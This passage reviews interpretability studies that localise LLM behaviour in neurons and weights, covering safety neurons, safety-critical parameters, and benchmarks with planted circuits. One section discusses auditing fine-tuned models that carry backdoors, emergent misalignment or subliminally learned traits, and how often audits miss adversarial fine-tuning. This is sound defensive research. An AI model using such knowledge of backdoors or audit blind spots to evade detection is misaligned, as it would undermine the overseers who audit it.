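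This choice settles part of the localisation question before the search begins, because the training could not change the attention blocks. Whatever made the model safer therefore had to involve the MLP neurons. Copying the activations of all of them would reproduce the safety-tuned model exactly. The experiment can still show how few are enough to reproduce its safety behaviour.

### Scoring and patching

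The two versions compared were the chat-tuned and safety-tuned models. Both read 200 prompts, each followed by the chat-tuned model's own response. Chen and colleagues recorded every neuron's activation at each response token and calculated

change score of neuron i = √( Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − a′ᵢⱼ)² / N )

Here aᵢⱼ and a′ᵢⱼ are the neuron's activations in the two models at token j, and N is the number of response tokens, about 40,000. Suppose safety training raises a neuron's activation by 0.3 at half the tokens and lowers it by 0.3 at the other half. The difference in means is zero, but the change score is 0.3. Scoring the neurons in all layers takes one forward pass per model for each text. The change score measures how much a neuron changed, not whether the change made the answers safer.

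To test that, the researchers patched the top-ranked neurons while the model wrote its answer. For each new token, they

1. ran the safety-tuned model on the text so far and saved the selected neurons' activations;
2. ran the less safe model on the same text with those activations inserted;
3. added the token that the patched model predicted, and started again.

Every token needs two forward passes, so testing one set of neurons on 200 prompts, with answers of up to 128 tokens, takes up to 51,200 passes.

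This is sufficiency in the "supplying" sense. The inserted activations come from a complete safety-tuned model running alongside the patched one, so they also carry the effects of unselected neurons. A stricter test would copy only the selected neurons' learned factors and let the patched model compute everything else.

### How much safety 20,000 neurons restored

A separate model scored how harmful each answer was, and its scores had a correlation of −0.77 with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings. The answers became gradually safer as the researchers patched more neurons. They chose to patch the top 20,000, which is 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma.

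The paper's headline is that about 5 percent of neurons restore 90 percent of safety performance. This applies to the chat-tuned models, and it seems to come from dividing one harm score by another. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, the patched Gemma scored −12.6 and the safety-tuned Gemma −13.6, which gives 93 percent. But the chat-tuned Gemma already scored −8.2 without any patching, or 60 percent by the same measure. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between the two models the patch closed. For Gemma, that is 4.4 points out of 5.4, or 81 percent. The table gives this share for all the reported scores:

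| Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, chat-tuned | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral, chat-tuned | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma, chat-tuned | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| Llama 2, base | 67% | 64% | 67% | 81% |
| Mistral, base | 66% | 62% | 132% | 101% |
| Gemma, base | 63% | 64% | 46% | 74% |

A figure above 100 percent means the patched model was safer than the safety-tuned one. On average, patching closed 84 percent of the gap for chat-tuned models and 74 percent for base models. The effect carried over to four benchmarks that the researchers had not used to select the neurons. The patched models also predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Perplexity rose from 5.1 to 5.6 for the base version of Llama 2 and stayed at 5.4 for the chat-tuned version.

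Twenty thousand neurons is still a large set. Chen and colleagues describe their aim as finding a minimal set, but they chose a round number at which performance was close to the safety-tuned model's and did not test whether each neuron was needed. They also conclude that safety alignment relies on these neurons, but restoring safety in a less safe model does not test whether the neurons are necessary.

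### Random controls and repeated training

As a control, the researchers patched 20,000 random neurons, matching the number of selected neurons in each layer. This had no visible effect on safety, and the difference from patching the selected neurons was statistically significant in every model. Few of the studies in earlier sections matched their random units by layer so carefully.

The control with random neurons shows that the differences between the models are concentrated in the selected neurons, but not that those neurons have a special connection with safety. Copying an activation does nothing if it is the same in both models, and safety training had left most neurons nearly unchanged. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was about 0.035. Copying the random neurons was therefore unlikely to change the answers much. A test for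 a special connection with safety would compare the selected neurons with others that changed just as much for another reason.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tests individual neurons more strictly. It covers ten models and uses a probe to narrow the search to about a thousand neurons before testing each one exactly. It compares each neuron's effect with those of 300 control neurons, drawn from each layer in proportion to the number of candidates there, and corrects for the number of tests. Without the correction, a thousand tests at the usual 5 percent level would confirm about 50 neurons by chance. Chen and colleagues tested their neurons only in large groups, so many of their 20,000 neurons may contribute nothing.

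When Chen and colleagues repeated both stages of training with five random seeds, the selected sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent, far more than the sets that sparse probes selected for hallucination. But all five runs started from the same base model and used the same data. The change score also favours neurons with large activations. A 10 percent increase adds 0.5 to an activation of 5, but only 0.01 to an activation of 0.1. Some neurons may therefore rank highly after almost any training.

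Most of the selected neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral were in the later layers, but Gemma's were mainly in the first and last layers, with the highest-scoring ones in the early layers. A search limited to the later layers would have missed many of Gemma's top neurons.

### Overlap with helpfulness

To test whether the neurons were specific to safety, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the models on other preferences, such as more helpful answers or better reasoning, and ranked the neurons again. The helpfulness ranking was very similar to the safety ranking, and about 15,000 neurons were important in both. If each set contained 20,000 neurons, the Jaccard overlap is 15,000/25,000, or 0.6. Two random sets of that size in Llama 2 would share about 1,100 neurons.

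The rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to the safety ranking, so large activations can't be the whole explanation. Safety and helpfulness training seem to share something that the other kinds lack, possibly an effect on how a model responds to a request. Suppose a neuron promotes the words that open a refusal. Safety training would make it more active on harmful prompts, and helpfulness training might make it less active in general, so it would rank highly for both.

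Chen and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the helpfulness-trained one. Harm scores fell by 8.3 to 12.9 points, depending on the model, and helpfulness scores fell by 1.1 to 3.5. Copying in the opposite direction reversed both effects. The researchers see this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. In their account, safety and helpfulness use the same neurons but require different activations.

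The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it patched 15,000 neurons at once. Perhaps 5,000 of them affect safety and another 5,000 affect helpfulness, and both groups happen to change in both kinds of training. Patching smaller groups would show whether one behaviour can change without the other.

A "safety neuron" here is a neuron whose activation changed a lot during safety training. Under either account, the name is misleading if it suggests that the neuron's function is safety. When the researchers translated the top neurons' output vectors into words, they found nothing related to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and a third closing brackets. The researchers say they identified which neurons affect safety, but not how those neurons affect it.

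The neurons can still be used to predict whether an answer will be harmful before the model writes any of it. A classifier given the activations of 1,500 of them at the end of the prompt, and trained on BeaverTails, averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on four other benchmarks. Using such a classifier to decline risky prompts lowered the average harm score of the remaining answers. The selected neurons predicted harm better than random ones on average, especially in small sets. Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar pattern for hallucination.

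### Training or protecting safety-critical weights

Neurons that changed during safety training may not be the best place to make a model safer. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, scored single weights in all parts of the network. Their method needs only one version of the model. It answers harmful prompts, and a second model, Llama Guard, estimates the probability that each answer is safe. The average of these probabilities is S, and the score of a weight θᵢ is

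score of θᵢ = | σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ |

The slope measures how much S responds to a small change in the weight, and the standard deviation σ stands for how far the weight is likely to move during training. A weight with σ = 0.02 and a slope of 3 scores 0.06, so it ranks above a weight with σ = 0.01 and a slope of 5, which scores 0.05. A single weight has no standard deviation, so σ presumably describes the spread of weights in the same matrix. If so, it affects the ranking only between weights in different matrices.

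A model generates an answer by choosing one token at a time, and these discrete choices can't be differentiated. Qi and colleagues therefore replaced each chosen token with a weighted mixture of possible tokens when they calculated the gradients.

In dense models, the highest-scoring weights were mainly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information attention heads copy between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mainly in the MLP experts of the late layers, so the location found in one kind of model is a poor guide to the location in the other. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers added up the scores of all the weights in each layer, and a mixture-of-experts model has most of its weights in its experts. That could explain the shift from attention to MLP blocks, but not the shift from middle to late layers.

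The value matrices in the dense-model results belong to attention blocks, so Chen and colleagues' search, which covered only MLP neurons, could not have found them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a change score shows where past training altered the activations, while a slope shows where future changes to the weights would affect safety most.

Qi and colleagues used their ranking to make three base models safer. They trained only the top 1 percent of weights, for 100 steps, on examples of safe answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded:

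| Model | Before training | Random 1% trained | SafeLoRA, the best rival method | Top 1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 46.2 | 17.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 32.7 | 13.6 | 5.2 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 10.1 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 9.1 percent for Llama 3 in what appears to be the same experiment, but the advantage over random weights is large with either set of figures. The advantage also persisted when they trained more weights, unlike the one in Syed's work on reasoning loops. When they trained 5 percent of the weights, the model still let through more than 20 percent of the requests if the weights were chosen at random, compared with about 6 percent for the selected weights.

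The random weights came from the whole network, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing particular weights from the effect of choosing particular layers and matrices. It shows where training can add safe behaviour quickly, which is what a ranking by slope should find. It doesn't show where safe behaviour was located in the base models, because they had not yet had any safety training.

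### Keeping a model safe during further training

Training a safe model for a new task often makes it less safe, even if the training data are harmless. Qi and colleagues tried to prevent this by training only the 10 percent of weights with the lowest safety scores and freezing the rest. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

| | Before training | Random 10% trained | Lowest-scoring 10% trained |
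|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 71.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, HarmBench | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

The model learned the task equally well in both cases, so the low-scoring weights were not simply weights that do nothing. The pattern was the same for two other models and two other tasks. With the protected weights frozen, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak. With random weights frozen instead, it rose by 8.8 to 11.4 and 15.3 to 17.8 points. The abstract's claim that the loss stays within 1 percent is slightly too strong, since the rise with the protected weights frozen reached 2.0 points.

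This is good evidence for the ranking as a whole, but it does not show that safety depends on a small region. The method protects 90 percent of the weights, so the result is compatible with a safety region that covers much of the model. Showing that safety depends on the top 1 percent would require freezing only those weights and training all the others. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the existence of "safety regions" is a common assumption.

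Protecting important weights can also help when developers quantize a model, which means compressing it by storing its weights less precisely. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds that quantization makes models less safe, especially in languages other than English. Identifying the weights most important for safety and fairness and preserving them during compression reduces the damage without retraining.

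### Choosing neurons by what they read and write

The searches above need either two versions of a model or a second model to judge its answers. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training or labelled examples. For each neuron, they used the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description of those passages, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's output. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude, or a simple similarity search, then picked neurons that matched a concept such as a type of harm.

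These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream, and they normally derive that vector from examples. Shone and Dunlap used the neurons' output vectors instead, and these steered models about as well as trained methods did. This fits their earlier finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, since a vector with two meanings would have unwanted side effects.

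The gap in detection is unsurprising because a trained classifier can combine many weak signals and learn the boundary between harmful and harmless from labelled examples. Neurons are more attractive when no labelled examples exist yet, as with a new type of misuse.

### Auditing a fine-tuned model against its base

Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal training that an auditor doesn't know about. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base. They studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, where a model is trained on another model's outputs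 and acquires a trait that those outputs never mention.

The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor discover what that behaviour was. The main advantage is that the auditor can work from the weights, which change when a backdoor is trained into the model. Someone who only talks to the model may never type the trigger.

Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes auditing easier, because a description of a neuron in the base model still helps explain what it does after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had likewise concluded that safety neurons already exist in base models and that safety training uses them. But their training method could only rescale existing neurons, so it could not have produced any other result.

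Model organisms may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines several kinds, in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An auditing agent with access to the activation differences did significantly better than agents that could only prompt the model. But the traces largely disappeared when the training data also included ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that they came from overfitting to a narrow dataset. The paper warns that such models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat models. An auditor who compares neurons might therefore do much worse on a model trained on varied data.

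Harmful fine-tuning is hard to detect even with access to the training data and to the model before and after training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gave an agent this access and ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models. The best version of the agent detected 56.2 percent of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the harmless cases. To measure how much a comparison of neurons adds, one could give the same agent a list of the neurons that changed most and count how many of the missed attacks it then catches.

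## Planted answers: benchmarks that test the localisation methods

Most of the evidence so far comes from altering the units that a search selected. This can show that those units matter, but not that the search found the right ones, because nobody knows which units a naturally trained network uses. A search may return 50 units that pass every ablation test and still miss 50 that matter more. Several different sets may also suffice, as in the max(a, b) network.

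*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, reports a "circuit class" when several circuits reproduce the same operation. For addition and multiplication, the search returned circuits with no components when it replaced components with their averages, presumably because the averages alone were enough to pass the test. The study excluded those results.

Researchers can work around the problem in two ways. They can plant the answer by building a behaviour into units they choose, and then check whether a method finds those units. Or they can score every method on the same tasks with the same measure, which doesn't require a true answer.

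### Writing new sentences into known neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted 156 sentences in four language models. Each sentence defined something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had been trained on older text, so they could not have memorised these sentences already. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model, picked 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons at random across all layers, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. In a second version they picked 1 percent.

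They then ran five localisation methods, each of which selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer:

- Activations ranks neurons by how active they are.
- Integrated gradients is the score behind knowledge neurons.
- Zero-Out ablates every neuron singly.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from pruning, learn a gate for every neuron. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the sentence probable, and the model's own weights stay frozen.

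The score is recall, the share of the planted neurons that appear in the selection.

A second benchmark uses passages that the models had memorised in their original training, including poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses. The researchers selected neurons for one passage, switched them off, and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They measured the same thing for the other memorised passages, to see what else the model had lost. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, when each method selected 0.5 percent of the neurons per layer:

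| Method | Recall of planted neurons | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-Out | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random choice | about 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

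All five methods did far better than chance, but the recall figures are inflated because each selection was five times as large as the planted set. When Hard Concrete selected exactly as many neurons as the researchers had planted, it found between 46 and 56 percent of them, depending on the model.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. This holds at the top of the ranking, where the two gate methods significantly outperformed integrated gradients in 47 of 48 comparisons of recall and 11 of 12 comparisons of deletion. The order lower down differs between the benchmarks. In the table, Activations beats integrated gradients at finding planted neurons but not at deleting a passage.

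Zero-Out performs poorly even though it measures the effect of each neuron exactly. Chang and colleagues attribute the gate methods' advantage to masking many neurons at once, whereas the other methods consider each neuron separately.

Hard Concrete also did the most damage to other passages, but it erased more of the target too, so the methods should be compared at equal amounts of forgetting. In Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete with 0.1 percent of the neurons per layer lowered the score by 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 on other passages. Integrated gradients needed 0.5 percent for a similar effect on the target (30.3 points), but lowered the score on other passages by only 2.1. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete did slightly less damage to other passages for the same amount of forgetting. These results suggest that Hard Concrete can erase a passage with far fewer neurons, but not that the neurons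 it finds are clearly more specific to that passage.

Some of the damage fell on related passages. Removing the neurons for one mailing address also impaired GPT-2 XL's recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods can't isolate one passage, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The deletion test can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can the planted sentences, because each model received only one.

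The results are also relevant to narrowing a search by layer. Removing about 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL erased the target passage much better when the neurons were spread over 47 layers than when they all came from one layer. The only exception was layer 1, where the removal damaged all the passages. The methods also found fewer of the planted neurons when they ranked the neurons of all layers together than when they selected a fixed share from each layer. But the researchers had scattered the planted neurons evenly over the layers, so selecting a fixed share gave the methods information about the neurons' location that they would not have in a natural case.

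A good method may fall short of perfect recall, because a neuron chosen at random may be almost inactive on the planted sentence. Its new output vector then contributes almost nothing, and the method should leave it out. A follow-up, *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared methods, including those from this study, for removing memorised noise and backdoors. Most of the earlier methods traded speed against effectiveness, and a new one, Balanced Subnet, did better.

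### A common measure of faithfulness

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is public and has two tracks. The first track covers circuits, which are sets of components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them. The tasks are picking the right name in a sentence about two people, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

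To test a circuit, the benchmark keeps the circuit intact and replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, which usually has a different answer. It then measures m, the gap between the logits of the two answers:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the gap in the untouched model, and m_none is the gap when the whole model takes its activations from the counterfactual prompt. If these are 4 and −4, and the circuit alone gives 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, also allows activations to be replaced with zeros or averages.

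A single score depends on how large a circuit the researcher chose to keep. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of connections kept. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favour the right answer. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against that answer. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that match the full model, including its weaknesses, and its best value is 0.

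Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits that keep less than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the score. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a very small set of important connections.

The best method on average was attribution patching applied to connections, with gradients averaged along a path from the counterfactual prompt to the real one. On the name task in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every connection scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the gradient method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to use fewer examples for the exact method, and the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. But a method that learns a mask over all the connections at once was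 not the best either, although gate methods were best in the memorisation study.

### Causal variables and plain dimensions

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores the result of one step of a calculation. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If some features of a hidden vector hold the carry, then copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

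Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in the hidden vector guided by the hypothesised calculation, did best. The other methods learned a mask over existing features. Among these, the plain dimensions of the hidden vector did better than sparse autoencoder features in all 16 comparisons of average scores across layers, though sometimes by only a point. For the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions given to Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 77 percent for the learned directions, 63 for plain dimensions and 51 for autoencoder features.

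Mueller and colleagues call these plain dimensions neurons, but they are coordinates of a hidden vector, not MLP neurons, and the mask could keep many of them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against autoencoders than for small sets of neurons. A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. No method located the carry well in either model, perhaps because the models don't add by carrying.

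*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes new methods submitted by outside teams. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask, which gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task. The best earlier method on that task, exact patching, scored 2.30. Another team scored connections on resampled data and dropped those whose scores changed sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but also a poor 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where older methods scored 0.09 to 0.16. No method won overall, and the organisers did not compare how much compute the methods needed.

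In the second track, adding nonlinear functions to the learned directions raised Llama's average score for the country a city is in from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have.

### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues applied the same measure of faithfulness to single neurons, with averages as the replacement values. They paired it with a second measure:

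completeness = (m_without − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_without is the gap when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the job.

The max(a, b) network shows why both faithfulness and completeness are useful. With a = 1, b = 0.9 and zeros as the replacement values, a circuit that contains only a has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But removing a leaves an output of 0.9, so the circuit's completeness is 0.9, which shows that the search missed b, a backup. Adding b to the circuit lowers its completeness to 0.

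The task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are", not "is". The researchers selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. They seem to have ablated only MLP neurons, leaving the attention blocks intact.

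When the researchers used coordinates of the MLP blocks' output instead of the neurons' activations, circuits had to be about 100 times as large. They suggest this is because a nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives single neurons a special role that single output coordinates lack. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates as their "neurons", which made neurons look much less sparse than autoencoder features.

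The scoring method accounted for the rest of the gap. Integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, still needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features. A stabilised gradient like the one Ernst and colleagues used closed the gap in one pass. Arora and colleagues also report that it was the best attribution method on MIB.

Connections were much harder to reduce than neurons, so a short list of important neurons can still need a very long account of how they work together. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections among them to pass 80 percent faithfulness.

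The researchers also traced how the model answers the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the group changed the answer in line with its label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. These results show that small groups of neurons can steer the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are sufficient to produce it.

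### Transformers with a known circuit

In subject-verb agreement the true circuit is still unknown. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built small transformers whose circuits they did know. An existing tool, Tracr, can compile a short program directly into transformer weights, but the result is unlike a trained network, since most of its weights and activations are zero. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled ones, with three requirements:

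1. The new model must give the right answers.
2. If one step of the program takes its value from another input, and the matching component of the new model does the same, the two outputs must agree.
3. If a component that matches no step takes its activation from another input, the output must not change.

Earlier training of this kind lacked the third requirement, so components outside the intended circuit could affect the answer, and the circuit did not fully explain how the network produced it.

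The collection has 86 models. On the first 16, removing connections one at a time whenever this did little damage clearly beat learning a mask over whole components. Attribution with integrated gradients was also competitive, but plain attribution did badly.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, added eight models to the collection and used it to train a search method. Their neural network learns from 25 models which connections belong to a circuit, then scores the connections of models it has not seen. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946. A competing method, which was adapted from a tool for explaining other networks and starts from scratch on each model, reached 0.950. Training across models therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, and the network may have learned traces of how researchers plant circuits, which would not exist in an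 ordinary model. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits for now.

### Whether planted answers are easier to find

A planted answer may be easier to find than a natural one, because training forces it into the chosen units. The number of units also matters. In Chang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, with selections as large as the planted set, integrated gradients found 13.8 percent of the planted neurons when the sentence was in 0.1 percent of all neurons, and 4.3 percent when it was in 1 percent. A memory spread more widely could be even harder to find. InterpBench also discourages backups outside the circuit, which natural transformers have, because its third requirement penalises any other component that affects the answer.

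One reply is that planted answers set a minimum standard, so a method that fails on them deserves little trust elsewhere. There is also some evidence that the planted cases are realistic. Gupta and colleagues found that their models' weights were distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models than compiled weights are. Their models also behaved more like ordinary ones when they removed the components that a circuit search had rejected. In the memorisation study, the two methods that were best at finding planted sentences were also best at deleting natural ones.

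MIB gives a less reassuring comparison. It includes one small model with a planted circuit for the name task, alongside ordinary models that do the same task:

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution, average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
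| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The method in the first row did well everywhere, but the second-best method on the planted circuit was far behind on both ordinary models. Exact patching did worse than chance on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2, so a method that fails a planted test can still do well on an ordinary model. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. AUROC measures whether a method ranks the planted connections above the others, while CMD measures whether the selected connections reproduce the behaviour. CMD also favours methods that use the same counterfactual replacements as the test. One planted model is also very little evidence. Still, a method's score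 on planted circuits is not enough reason to choose it for an ordinary model.

A harder benchmark could also plant redundancy. Researchers could train the same sentence into two separate sets of neurons, each able to produce it alone, and count how many methods return both sets and how many return only one.
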